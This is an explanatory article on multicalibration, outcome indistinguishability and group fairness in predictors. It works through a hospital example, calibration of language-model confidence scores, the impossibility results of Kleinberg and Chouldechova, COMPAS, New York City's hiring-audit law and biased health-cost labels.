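Other tests can reveal more, and then it matters whether one model has to pass all of them. Suppose stays can last up to 20 days, every actual stay lasts at most 10, and half last at most 5. The true mean is at most 7.5 days, but a predictor gives 10. A model in which every stay lasts exactly 10 days passes a test that checks how many stays last at most 10 days. A model in which half the patients leave on the first day and half stay for 20 passes the same kind of test for 5 days. Both models have a mean of 10, but no model with that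 mean passes both tests. Dwork and colleagues therefore define a stricter version, which requires a single model to match the predicted statistics and pass every test.

*The Scope of Multicalibration* (Noarov and Roth, 2023) determined which single statistics can be calibrated within groups. Under mild conditions, a statistic can be calibrated this way exactly when combining any two sets of people with the same value always gives that value again. Medians qualify, since two groups with a median stay of four days have a combined median of four days. Variance does not qualify, and neither does expected shortfall, the average cost of, say, the most expensive 5% of patients, although a developer can calibrate expected shortfall together with the cost at which that 5% begins. The result covers more statistics than the averages in *Beyond Bernoulli*. *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable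 Properties* (2025) uses the same criterion.

### Predictions made one after another

The results so far assume a fixed population, but a hospital's patients change with the seasons and with its own decisions. *Defensive Generation* drops this assumption. In each round a record arrives, the method predicts a distribution over outcomes, and then the outcome occurs. An adversary may choose the records and outcomes. For each test, consider the difference between the total of its outputs on the real outcomes and the total expected if outcomes were drawn from the predicted distributions. After T rounds this difference is at most of order √T, so the average difference per round is at most of order 1/√T. Chance alone would produce a difference of about this size even if the real outcomes came from the predicted distributions.

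| Outcome | Example | What the tests can see of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One of several categories | The next word in a text | The whole distribution |
| A number | A student's test score | The averages of y, y², y³ and so on, up to a chosen power |
| Several numbers at once | Rainfall in all 50 American states | The means and how the numbers vary together |

*Online Multivalid Learning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) had already handled means and higher moments in sequence, but only for a finite list of tests. The new method can handle infinitely many because it does not process them one by one. Each test's output must be a weighted sum of a few statistics of the outcome, such as y and y², with weights that depend on the record and the prediction. A test's total gap is then the sum, over all rounds, of its weights times the errors in the predicted statistics.

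If the weights are combinations of a fixed set of features, the method only has to track one vector, which records the sum of feature times error for each feature. Each test's gap is at most the length of this vector times the size of the test's coefficients. When there are too many features to write down, the method can use a formula called a kernel to calculate the necessary sums directly from pairs of records. One kernel covers every decision tree of a given depth.

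The method keeps the vector short by choosing each prediction so that, whatever the outcome, the new error doesn't on average point in the same direction as the accumulated errors. The squared length then grows by at most a constant each round, so the length after T rounds is at most of order √T.

This strategy corrects past errors without predicting the next outcome. Suppose the only test compares average costs, and costs have so far exceeded the forecasts. The safest forecast is then the highest possible cost, because the shortfall cannot grow. Forecasts that jumped between the highest and lowest possible cost would keep the average right but be useless to patients. Tests that take the forecasts as input detect this, as they do with yes-or-no outcomes.

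The guarantee can also require many students before it becomes useful. For students described by n yes-or-no features and all groups that a decision tree of depth r can pick out, the bound on the total difference grows as n^r × √T. With 20 features and a depth of 3, ignoring other factors, the bound on the average difference falls below 1 only after 64 million students. Actual errors may be much smaller than this worst-case bound.

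### Text from language models

A language model also predicts in sequence. It gives a distribution over the next token (a word or part of one), draws a token from it, and repeats. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, asked whether training a model only to predict the next token also makes longer passages realistic. Their distinguishers read a document up to some point, then the next k tokens from either the real document or the model.

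They prove that a recurrent neural network, an older design that processes text one token at a time, can pass all such tests up to a given size and running time. Developers don't need to know the tests. They train a network to minimise the usual next-token loss, then train a slightly larger one. If the larger network lowers the loss by less than ε²/(4k), they keep the smaller one.

The proof uses an improvement step like the one in the algorithm for distributions. If some test had an advantage above ε against the smaller network, a slightly larger network could incorporate that test and reduce the loss by more than ε²/(4k). This can happen only a limited number of times, because the loss can't fall below zero. With an alphabet of 100 characters, passages of 10 characters and an ε of 0.1, the limit is about 18,000. Choosing the first size at random from ten times that many sizes therefore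 gives at least a 90% chance that two networks are enough.

The theorem assumes that training finds the network with the lowest loss, which ordinary training may not do, and Cao and Vempala leave open how many documents training needs. The size of the network doesn't depend on the length of the documents, but its running time can grow exponentially with k. This seems unavoidable for some texts. For example, a short program can check a claim about the prime factors of a large number, but nobody knows a fast way to find those factors to complete a sentence.

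The result is about text in general, not groups of people. Like the group tests, this test can miss errors that affect only a small group. At a tolerance of 0.1, a model that garbled every passage in a dialect making up 1% of the text could still pass.

### Confidence in a model's answers

Researchers have applied calibration within groups more directly to whether a language model's answer is correct, which is a yes-or-no question. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a confidence score that is calibrated overall but too high for academic citations and too low for US state capitals. The groups are sets of prompts, which may overlap.

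Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, add groups based on the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Another language model answers questions about this reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty. They tested the method on answers by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to two collections of exam questions (MMLU and MMLU-Pro) and two of factual questions (TriviaQA and PopQA). The table gives the average squared error of the confidence scores on answers that were not used to fit the correction.

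| Average squared error | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One correction for all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Groups by topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Groups by reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both kinds of group | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Using both kinds of group lowered the error by 4.5% to 15.0% more than using topics alone. But the original scores were poor, and the correction that ignored groups accounts for 65% to 86% of the total improvement. Hansen and colleagues found something similar for badly calibrated models on tabular data.

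In computer security, grouping answers by topic missed a large difference in accuracy. Among answers with a corrected confidence between 70% and 80%, the average confidence was 76.1% and 74.7% were right, so the scores looked calibrated. But only 50.0% were right when the written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the rest. These percentages imply groups of just 34 and 53 answers, but a 40-point gap is too large to be chance.

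Fedorova and colleagues warn that the correction needs labelled examples from the kind of use it is meant for, and each corrected predictor did best on the benchmark that supplied its examples. They define groups by features of the questions and reasoning, so the results don't show whether the scores are equally reliable for different groups of users.

The amount of data also matters when a language model grades other models' answers. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies MCGrad, the method developed at Meta, to such grades. MCGrad reduced calibration error within groups more than two corrections that ignore groups did, in all 14 combinations of data set and bias. Two simpler group methods sometimes failed to beat those corrections, mostly on the two smallest data sets.

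## Does it make groups equal?

Outcome indistinguishability does not make groups equal. All the corrections described so far bring predictions closer to each group's recorded outcomes. If those outcomes differ between groups, an outcome-indistinguishable predictor's predictions differ too. The hospital's two-rate predictor gives the majority 0.95 and G 0.45 because those are their recovery rates.

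### A test that compares two groups

Dwork and colleagues illustrate this with the two-group distinguisher that the hospital's uniform score failed earlier. The distinguisher outputs 0 with probability equal to the gap between the outcome rates of groups S and T.

If S and T have the same real outcome rate, the test outputs 1 nearly every time on real outcomes, so an outcome-indistinguishable predictor must give the two groups nearly equal average scores. Suppose patients admitted on weekdays and at weekends both recover 90% of the time, but the predictor's average scores for them are 0.92 and 0.82. On simulated outcomes the recovery rates differ by 0.10, so the test outputs 1 only 90% of the time and has an advantage of about 0.10.

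If real outcomes differ between the groups, the same test detects a predictor that equalises them. The test outputs 1 half the time on real outcomes for the majority and G.

| Scores for the majority and G | Gap in simulated outcomes | Test outputs 1 | Size of the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.45 (exact rates) | 0.50 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.92 and 0.72 (partly equalised) | 0.20 | 80% | 0.30 |
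| 0.90 and 0.90 (equalised) | 0 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 0.45 and 0.95 (reversed) | 0.50 | 50% | 0 |

In the last row, a predictor that swaps the two groups' rates passes the two-group test, because the test measures only the size of the gap. The single-group tests detect the swap. They also make the two-group test unnecessary, because if the average score in each group is within α of the real rate, the gap between the groups can be wrong by at most 2α.

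### Statistical parity and equalized odds

Statistical parity requires the same share of each group to receive a given decision, such as being sent home from the hospital. Equalized odds requires this separately among people with a yes outcome and among people with a no outcome. For example, among patients who would recover at home, the same share of each group must be sent home, and the same must hold among patients who need treatment.

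The table shows how the hospital's decisions perform with its cut-off of 0.5. The hospital sends every majority patient home whichever predictor it uses, so only the figures for G change. In the last column, the records separate the half of G with a 70% chance of recovery from the half with a 20% chance.

| Share sent home | Majority | G, scored 0.9 | G, scored 0.45 | G, scored 0.7 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
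| All patients | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Those who would recover | 100% | 100% | 0% | 78% |
| Those who need treatment | 100% | 100% | 0% | 27% |

The predictor with exact group rates fails both parity notions as badly as possible, while the hospital's original program, which sends home 55 members of G who need treatment, satisfies both exactly. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, note that in general only a program that gives everyone the same decision can satisfy both exactly.

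Better information narrows some of these gaps. With perfect predictions, the hospital would send home exactly the patients who would recover, so equalized odds would hold. But 95% of the majority and 45% of G would go home, so statistical parity would still fail.

### Why calibration and equal errors conflict

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the conflict extends beyond examples like this one. They considered three conditions on the scores given to two groups. The scores must be calibrated within each group, people with a yes outcome must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people with a no outcome. The last two, called balance conditions, extend equalized odds from decisions to scores. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have the same real rate of yes outcomes or the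 predictor is perfect.

The proof takes a few lines. Let y be the average score of patients who recover and x the average score of those who do not. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes the total of a group's scores equal to its number of recoveries, so for the majority and for G

0.05x + 0.95y = 0.95, which gives x = 19 × (1 − y),

0.55x + 0.45y = 0.45, which gives x = 0.82 × (1 − y).

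Both equations hold only if y = 1 and x = 0. Every patient who recovers must then have a score of 1, and every other patient a score of 0. If the two groups had the same rate, the equations would be identical, and a single score for everyone would satisfy all three conditions.

The argument uses calibration only to get each group's average score right, so the conflict already arises for multiaccurate predictors. Allowing small errors does not remove the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the three conditions nearly hold, the groups' rates must be nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. Suppose patients who recover have an average score of 0.95 in both groups. Then, by the equations, patients who do not recover have an average score of 0.95 in the majority and 0.04 in G.

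Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a similar result for yes-or-no labels, with the dispute over COMPAS, the risk tool in *State v. Loomis*, as the example. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the tool's maker, replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, meaning that the same share of people labelled high-risk reoffended in each group.

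Let p be a group's rate of reoffending, PPV the share of people labelled high-risk who do reoffend, FPR the share of non-reoffenders labelled high-risk, and FNR the share of reoffenders labelled low-risk. The rightly labelled high-risk people make up p(1 − FNR) of the group and the wrongly labelled ones (1 − p)FPR. Their ratio must match the one that PPV implies, so

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

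If two groups have the same PPV but different values of p, they cannot also have the same FPR and FNR. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If PPV and FNR had been the same for both groups, the formula would give Black defendants an FPR 1.6 times that of white defendants. Both sides in the dispute had correct figures. COMPAS was approximately calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at cut-offs of 4 and above on its ten-point scale, but its error rates differed at every cut-off she examined.

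### Should an audit ask for more than reality passes?

Dwork and colleagues describe evidence-based fairness as requiring, above all, that predictions reflect the evidence as closely as the available data and computing power allow. The true probabilities, p*, pass every test, so a failed audit always means that some group's predictions are wrong.

Failing a parity audit doesn't show that the predictions are wrong, since the true probabilities p* can also fail, and correcting the failure can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Suppose the hospital has the exact rates and wants to send home the same share of patients from each group while making as few mistakes as possible. No policy that does this makes fewer mistakes than sending everyone home, as the hospital's original program did. Wrong decisions then rise from 90 to 100 in 1,000, and all ten extra mistakes fall on members of G. Sending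 everyone home also minimises mistakes under equalized odds here, because the scores don't distinguish between patients within a group.

Kleinberg and colleagues give another reason to require calibration within groups. If 80% of people who score 0.7 in one group have the predicted outcome, but only 50% do in another, anyone using the scores has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to their group.

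Parity audits deliberately check for properties that reality may lack. Supporters of these audits can point to the 45 members of G who would have recovered at home. The two-rate predictor keeps all of them in hospital, but sends home all 855 majority patients who would also have recovered there. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the equivalent problem for risk scores, where people in the higher-scoring group who never have the bad outcome "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores".

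Chouldechova calculates the effect of unequal false positive rates when a high-risk label lengthens a sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between two groups is the extra time for a high-risk label multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the label adds two years and the rates differ by 20 percentage points, such people in one group get sentences nearly five months longer on average. Calibration does not remove that difference. One reply is that better prediction can reduce such differences without sacrificing accuracy, as when separating the halves of G raised the share of recovering patients sent home from 0% to 78%. But that works only if the records contain the necessary information. Otherwise, someone has to choose which kind of equality to give up.

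Supporters of parity can also object that recorded outcomes may themselves be biased, in which case predictions that match them preserve the bias. Statistical parity has a practical advantage here because an auditor can check it without knowing the true outcomes, as *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) points out. An employer never learns how rejected applicants would have done the job, so a full audit of calibration may be impossible. But a program that picks applicants at random also passes a check for statistical parity.

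Which argument is stronger depends on the decision. Chouldechova considers statistical parity well suited to jobs and university admissions, where the law may require equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), participants considered statistical parity appropriate in 43.3% of cases and equalized odds in 66.7%. Some objected that statistical parity overlooks real differences in rates between groups. The study covered one sensitive use, predicting child maltreatment, and participants might have answered differently about hiring.

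*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) connects the two positions through the causes of differences between groups. Someone first decides which features may legitimately carry these differences into the predictions. For example, an employer might accept differences that come from qualifications but not from an applicant's address. The adjusted predictor should come close to statistical parity if no feature is acceptable, and to predictive parity if all of them are. In the paper's experiment, moving towards statistical parity reduced both predictive parity and accuracy.

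This approach makes the choice explicit, but it doesn't suit every decision. If G's members recover less often because doctors refer them late, the cause is unjust, but ignoring its effect on recovery would send home patients who need treatment.

### Adjusting a predictor to meet a parity constraint

A developer can impose parity after building the predictor. In *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness*, Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2022) showed that a suitably multicalibrated predictor can be turned into decisions that meet a parity constraint with little computation. Their method keeps the scores and changes the cut-offs. They develop it for false positive rates and extend it to other constraints. In the hospital example, a false positive is a patient sent home who needed treatment.

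Each group g gets one weight, λ_g. For each person, the method adds up λ_g × (m_g − β_g) over all groups, where m_g is 1 for members of g and 0 for others, and β_g is the group's share of all people with a no outcome. If the sum is s, and 2 + s is positive, the person's cut-off is

(1 + s)/(2 + s).

The cut-off is the ordinary 0.5 when s is 0 and 0.67 when s is 1. Someone who belongs to several groups gets a cut-off that reflects all of them, so the method needs only one weight per group, not a separate cut-off for every combination.

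The weights start at 0. In each round, the method makes decisions with the current cut-offs and estimates every group's false positive rate. It then raises the weights of groups whose rate is too high and lowers those of groups whose rate is too low. For each decision, the final rule uses the cut-offs from a randomly chosen round.

None of this requires outcome data, because the scores are used instead. A patient with a score of 0.95 counts as 0.05 of a patient who needs treatment. The estimates are reliable only if the scores are accurate within each group and on each side of the cut-offs. The theorem therefore requires multicalibration with respect to the groups, the rules in a benchmark class, their combinations, and the cut-off rules.

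If the multicalibration error is at most α, the resulting decisions have an error rate at most 5α + 4√α above that of the best rule in the class that meets the constraint. The bound is loose. It allows 45 extra wrong decisions per 100 when α is 0.01, and still about 4 when α is 0.0001.

The method did well in an experiment that didn't meet the theorem's conditions. Globus-Harris and colleagues applied it to Pennsylvania census records, with overlapping groups by sex and race, using an ordinary boosted decision tree model without multicalibrating it first. With a tolerance of 0.01, the final rule had an error rate of 19.87% and a largest violation of 0.0098. Tightening the tolerance to 0.003 raised the error only modestly.

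However, their measure allows larger gaps for small groups, because it multiplies each gap in false positive rates by the share of the population who are in the group and whose outcome is no. In the hospital, that share is 5.5% for G, so a tolerance of 0.01 would allow G's false positive rate to differ from the overall rate by up to 18 percentage points.

They also used the Adult census data and a logistic regression model to compare their method with an established one that trains a new model in every round. Their method was competitive and did better at some levels of disparity, but it couldn't reach every level that the established method could. They attribute this limitation to starting from a model that was not multicalibrated.

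Xian and Zhao extended this kind of adjustment to decisions with more than two options and to programs that don't receive a person's group. When the group is missing, their method predicts it from the person's other records, and the multicalibration error of that prediction limits the remaining disparity. They cite a 2024 study by Cruz and Hardt, which found on real data that adjusting decisions after training gave a better balance of accuracy and parity than building the constraint into training. Xian and Zhao also explain that accuracy tends to drop faster as the permitted disparity nears zero because errors in the original scores reduce accuracy more there, in addition to the unavoidable loss from the constraint itself.

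These results weaken the case for training a predictor to satisfy parity. A hospital that keeps accurate scores can tighten, relax or replace the parity constraint later, whereas training for one constraint can destroy information needed to apply another.

### A law that compares selection rates

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires parity audits of automated tools that screen candidates for jobs or promotions. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. Employers may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. The groups are defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, so the audit would expose a classifier that accepts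 only Black men and white women. The employer must publish a summary of the audit, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

If the hospital's decisions were hiring decisions, the program with a uniform score would get a ratio of 1 for G, and the predictor with exact group rates would get 0. A tool can also have a good ratio and treat groups unequally. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role. This can happen if an audit pools several jobs. For example, a tool might select 60% of one group and 20% of another for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for office jobs. If each group sends equal numbers of applicants to both, the pooled rate is 40% for both groups.

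The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, has more money and staff in 2026 and investigates more actively. *Don't Try This in New York City*, a November 2026 client note from the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools.

An employer with a low ratio can't simply apply the adjustment described above, because federal law forbids employers to use different cut-offs by race or sex on employment-related tests. Globus-Harris and colleagues describe a similar obstacle in American consumer lending, where a lender may use demographic data to design and audit its process but may not consider race when deciding on a loan.

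## Which unfairness can pass every test?

Outcome indistinguishability deliberately does not require equal rates across groups. But a predictor can pass every test in its class and still be unfair to someone who asks only for accurate predictions. The tests rely on the outcomes, groups and features that somebody chose to record, and they check averages over many people.

### Biased records

Health systems in the United States run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. They choose them partly with commercial software, which by industry estimates scores about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores from one widely used program with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward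 everyone who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

To measure the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

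The program did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this gap to barriers such as poverty and distrust, and to how doctors treat Black patients. The scores were therefore well calibrated for cost but badly calibrated for health.

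A predictor that was outcome indistinguishable on cost would repeat this harm. The distinguishers would receive patients' records and costs, and in a test on Black patients, predicted costs would match real ones. Even a predictor that gave the true distribution of each patient's costs would favour white patients over equally sick Black ones.

If the records are biased, the algorithm that corrects a predictor can make a good one worse. Suppose the hospital in the running example counts patients as recovered if they do not come back, and 20 of the 55 members of G who need treatment never return because they live too far away. The records then show 65 recoveries in G instead of the true 45. A predictor that gives G the right score, 0.45, fails the group test at a tolerance of 0.01, because the test has an advantage of 0.02. After 14 updates, G's score is 0.55, which is above the cut-off, so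 the hospital sends all of G home and makes 55 wrong decisions in the group instead of 45.

The most effective response is to predict a different outcome. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest predicted risk.

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
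|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models are defensible, but the last selects nearly twice as many Black patients as the first. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Predicting a mixture of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Doctors, who made the final choice of patients, had corrected much less of the bias. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if they had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

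A better choice of outcome to predict can still be biased. A count of chronic conditions depends on diagnoses, and people who see doctors less often get fewer diagnoses. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists underdiagnosis among the common sources of biased labels, along with arrest records that reflect heavier policing of poorer neighbourhoods, and calls some measurement bias inevitable.

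### Repairing faulty or missing outcomes

If the developer knows how often the records are wrong, arithmetic can undo the error. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, study predictors whose outcomes come from several fallible annotators, such as doctors who disagree about a scan. If an annotator answers yes for a fraction a of the true noes and a fraction b of the true yeses, a group with a real rate of m has a recorded rate of a + (b − a)m, so

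m = (recorded rate − a)/(b − a).

For members of G in the hospital, b is 1 because the records include every real recovery, and a is 20/55, or 0.364. With these values, the recorded rate of 0.65 converts to the real rate of 0.45.

Hanada and Futami also show how to estimate a and b. With two annotators, a developer splits people into a low-scoring and a high-scoring group, then counts how often each annotator answers yes in each group and how often both do. These six frequencies determine the six unknowns, which are two error rates for each annotator and the real rate in each group. In experiments on partly synthetic data, the corrected estimates of calibration error closely tracked those from clean outcomes. Recalibrating a predictor to the faulty labels without this correction could make its true calibration worse. Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't generally solve the problem,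 and neither does a majority vote.

The method assumes that, among cases with the same true outcome, annotators make mistakes independently of one another and equally often at every score. Bias against a group breaks the second assumption. Across the hospital, 100 patients need treatment and the records wrongly list 20 of them as recovered, so an analyst who assumed one error rate for everybody would set a to 0.2. The corrected rate for G would be (0.65 − 0.2)/0.8, or about 0.56, and the hospital would still send G's patients home. The analyst needs a separate error rate for G, which usually means following up some of G's patients.

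Outcomes can also be missing. Once the hospital treats everyone in G, it no longer learns how many would have recovered without treatment. A lender likewise never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) treats this as a missing-data problem. It combines a model of the outcome with weights based on how likely each outcome was to appear in the data. The approach assumes that the recorded features explain whose outcomes are missing. If doctors sent home patients who looked well in ways they did not record, the estimates for everyone else will be too optimistic.

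For predictions made one after another, *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) gives the first known multicalibration algorithms that work when the developer sees outcomes for only some predictions. It uses importance sampling, which gives more weight to outcomes that the developer was unlikely to see. For example, the hospital could send home a random 5 of every 100 members of G and count each of their outcomes 20 times. On average this adds only half a wrong decision per 100 members of G, because 45% of them would recover without treatment and treating those people is also a wrong decision. But the hospital would be withholding treatment from people who more likely than not need it.

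Dwork, Reingold and Rothblum (2023), in *From the Real Towards the Ideal*, address records that are accurate but reflect an unfair world. A person's success depends on their past and present environment, so the goal is a predictor that is indistinguishable from the probabilities of a better world, built using only outcomes from the real one. They characterise exactly when this is possible, and their criterion is closely tied to whether outcomes are uncertain.

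Suppose that in the better world, each of the hospital's patients in G had a second, independent chance to recover. If everyone in G has a 45% chance each time, about 70% would recover. If each recovery was determined in advance, the rate would stay at 45%. Nobody can tell from real outcomes which case holds, so nobody can learn the right scores for this better world. Some other changes don't raise this problem. If earlier referral halved everyone's risk of not recovering, the rate would be 72.5% in both cases, though someone would still have to decide which better world to aim for.

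### Groups outside the class

A score of 0.45 for everyone in G passes G's own test, even though one half of G recovers 70% of the time and the other half 20%. Treating everyone in G leads to 20 more errors per 100 patients than telling the halves apart would. No test in a class that contains only G and the majority can detect these errors, so whoever chooses the groups also decides which errors an audit can find. Adding the halves to the class is not always enough. Their tests each have an advantage of only 0.0125, so the score would still pass with a tolerance of 0.02.

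In practice, the lists of groups are short. O'Neill and Costello report that implementations seldom combine more than two or three protected variables. The best response is to replace the list with every large group that a simple rule picks out, as Hébert-Johnson and colleagues intended. MCGrad's results on unlisted groups support this approach.

Tests can also miss unfairness to groups that are too small to measure. The observed rate is 0% whether none of three people in a group has the outcome or none of a hundred. O'Neill and Costello prefer a Bayesian estimate, (K + 1)/(N + 2) for K outcomes among N people, which gives 20% in the first case and about 1% in the second. They use such estimates to build a classifier that checks its yes-or-no predictions against the evidence for every subgroup in the data.

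Their classifier declines to answer when the evidence contradicts both answers. If 100 people have identical records and 50 of them have the outcome, predicting yes for all or no for all is wrong for half. Everyone in G would be in this position if the records could not separate the halves. The classifier was more accurate than the standard models, but only on the subgroups for which it gave an answer. A score of 0.45 already conveys the same uncertainty, and a doctor given either that score or no answer still has to decide whether to treat the patient.

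No method can protect a group that the records do not identify. When lenders and insurers have no data on race, auditors often infer it from surnames and addresses. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) shows that the estimated effect for each inferred group is a weighted mixture of the effects for the real groups. Suppose a proxy assigns 100 patients to G, but 30 of them belong to the majority. The recovery rate for the 100 patients is 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.95, or 0.60. An audit of the hospital's uniform score of 0.9 would report an error of 0.30 instead of 0.45. Correcting the score to 0.60 would not change anyone's treatment.

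Collecting the real data raises legal problems. As adopted in 2024, the European Union's AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only when other data will not suffice, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. In the United States, federal rules generally bar lenders outside the mortgage market from asking applicants their race. Such rules protect people from misuse of their data, but they also make it harder to find out whether a predictor works badly for them.

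### Missing features

Sometimes the records contain nothing that separates the halves of G. Every distinguisher works from the same records as the predictor, so a score of 0.45 passes however large the class of distinguishers is. Dwork and colleagues propose adding features over time. When the hospital introduces a blood test that separates the halves, it collects new training data that include the result, extends the distinguishers to use it, and restarts the algorithm from the old predictor.

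At a tolerance of 0.01, the tests for the two halves now succeed, each with an advantage of 0.0125. Nine updates for each half raise the score of the half that usually recovers from 0.45 to 0.501 and lower the other half's score from 0.45 to 0.399. The half that usually recovers now scores just high enough to be sent home, so errors in G fall from 45 to 25 per 100.

Restarting from the old predictor limits the total number of updates. A new feature does not change the old scores, so their average squared error against the outcomes stays the same, and every later update lowers it. The hospital's two-rate predictor has an error of 0.0675, and each update at a tolerance of 0.01 lowers it by at least 0.000075. The hospital can therefore make at most 900 more updates, no matter how many new tests its laboratory invents. If a new feature gives some distinguisher an advantage of 0.1, the update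 lowers the error by at least 0.0075, so the hospital can make at most nine updates of this size.

The bound holds only while Nature stays the same. If the patients or the available treatments change, the error can rise again and more updates become possible. The bound also does not cover small groups, since at this tolerance a blood test that matters to only 1% of patients would never lead the hospital to revise their scores. Because the old predictor passes every test until the new feature arrives, its test results don't show which feature to collect. Doctors who know the patients may have a better idea.

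### Two predictors and one patient

The tests check averages, so two predictors can pass the same ones and disagree about a particular person. Suppose G has 100 members and the records contain two yes-or-no features. Each feature splits G into a half that recovers 70% of the time and a half that recovers 20% of the time. Predictor A uses the first feature and predictor B the second. Both are calibrated within G and have the same squared error, but for 50 members one predicts a 70% chance of recovery and the other predicts 20%.

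| Members of G | Recover | Score from A | Score from B | Both, after reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features (25) | 100% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| First feature only (25) | 40% | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Second feature only (25) | 40% | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Neither feature (25) | 0% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) shows how to use such a disagreement to make the predictors agree more. Suppose predictors A and B differ by more than ε for a share α of the population. These people fall into two sets, those who score higher with A and those who score higher with B, and at least one set contains α/2 or more of the population. In that set, the average scores of A and B differ by more than ε, so at least one average is more than ε/2 away from the real rate. Shifting that predictor's scores in the set so that their average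 matches the real rate lowers its squared error by at least α/2 × (ε/2)², or αε²/8. The developer repeats this until the predictors agree about almost everyone. The process must end because each step lowers the error by at least this amount and the errors cannot fall below zero.

In the example, A gives 0.7 to the 25 patients with only the first feature, and B gives them 0.2. Both scores are wrong, because 40% of these patients recover. Two corrections for these patients and two for those with only the second feature bring both predictors to 0.4. Errors in G fall from 25 to 20 per 100.

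The number of records needed to reconcile the predictors depends on how closely they must agree, not on how complicated they are. Equally accurate predictors that differ substantially are a well-known problem in machine learning. Roth and colleagues conclude that this problem arises only because developers restrict themselves to one family of models. The reconciled predictor need not belong to that family.

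Reconciliation guarantees agreement, but the agreed scores can still be wrong. In the last column of the table, 25 patients who always recover still have a score of 0.7. The average score in G also fell from 0.45 to 0.425, so the hospital would have to run its group tests again.

Roth and colleagues also discuss an objection on behalf of someone they call Kasey. If two predictors agree about 99% of people and Kasey is in the remaining 1%, the guarantee doesn't help him. They reply that there are few people like Kasey, so an institution can send these cases to a panel of experts or use whichever score favours the person. This works if the 1% is spread over the population. But in the hospital, 1% is ten patients, and all ten could belong to G and make up a tenth of it. An auditor should therefore check which groups the remaining disagreements fall in.

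### Decisions that change the outcome

The discussion so far treats outcomes as fixed, but a hospital's decisions affect whether its patients recover. Suppose treatment raises the recovery rate in G from 45% to 90%, and every year the hospital refits its predictor to last year's recoveries without checking who was treated. When the score is 0.45, the hospital treats everyone in G, and 90% recover. The next year's score is therefore 0.9, so the hospital sends everyone in G home, and the rate drops back to 45%. Each predictor matches the data it was fitted to but is badly wrong in the year the hospital uses it.

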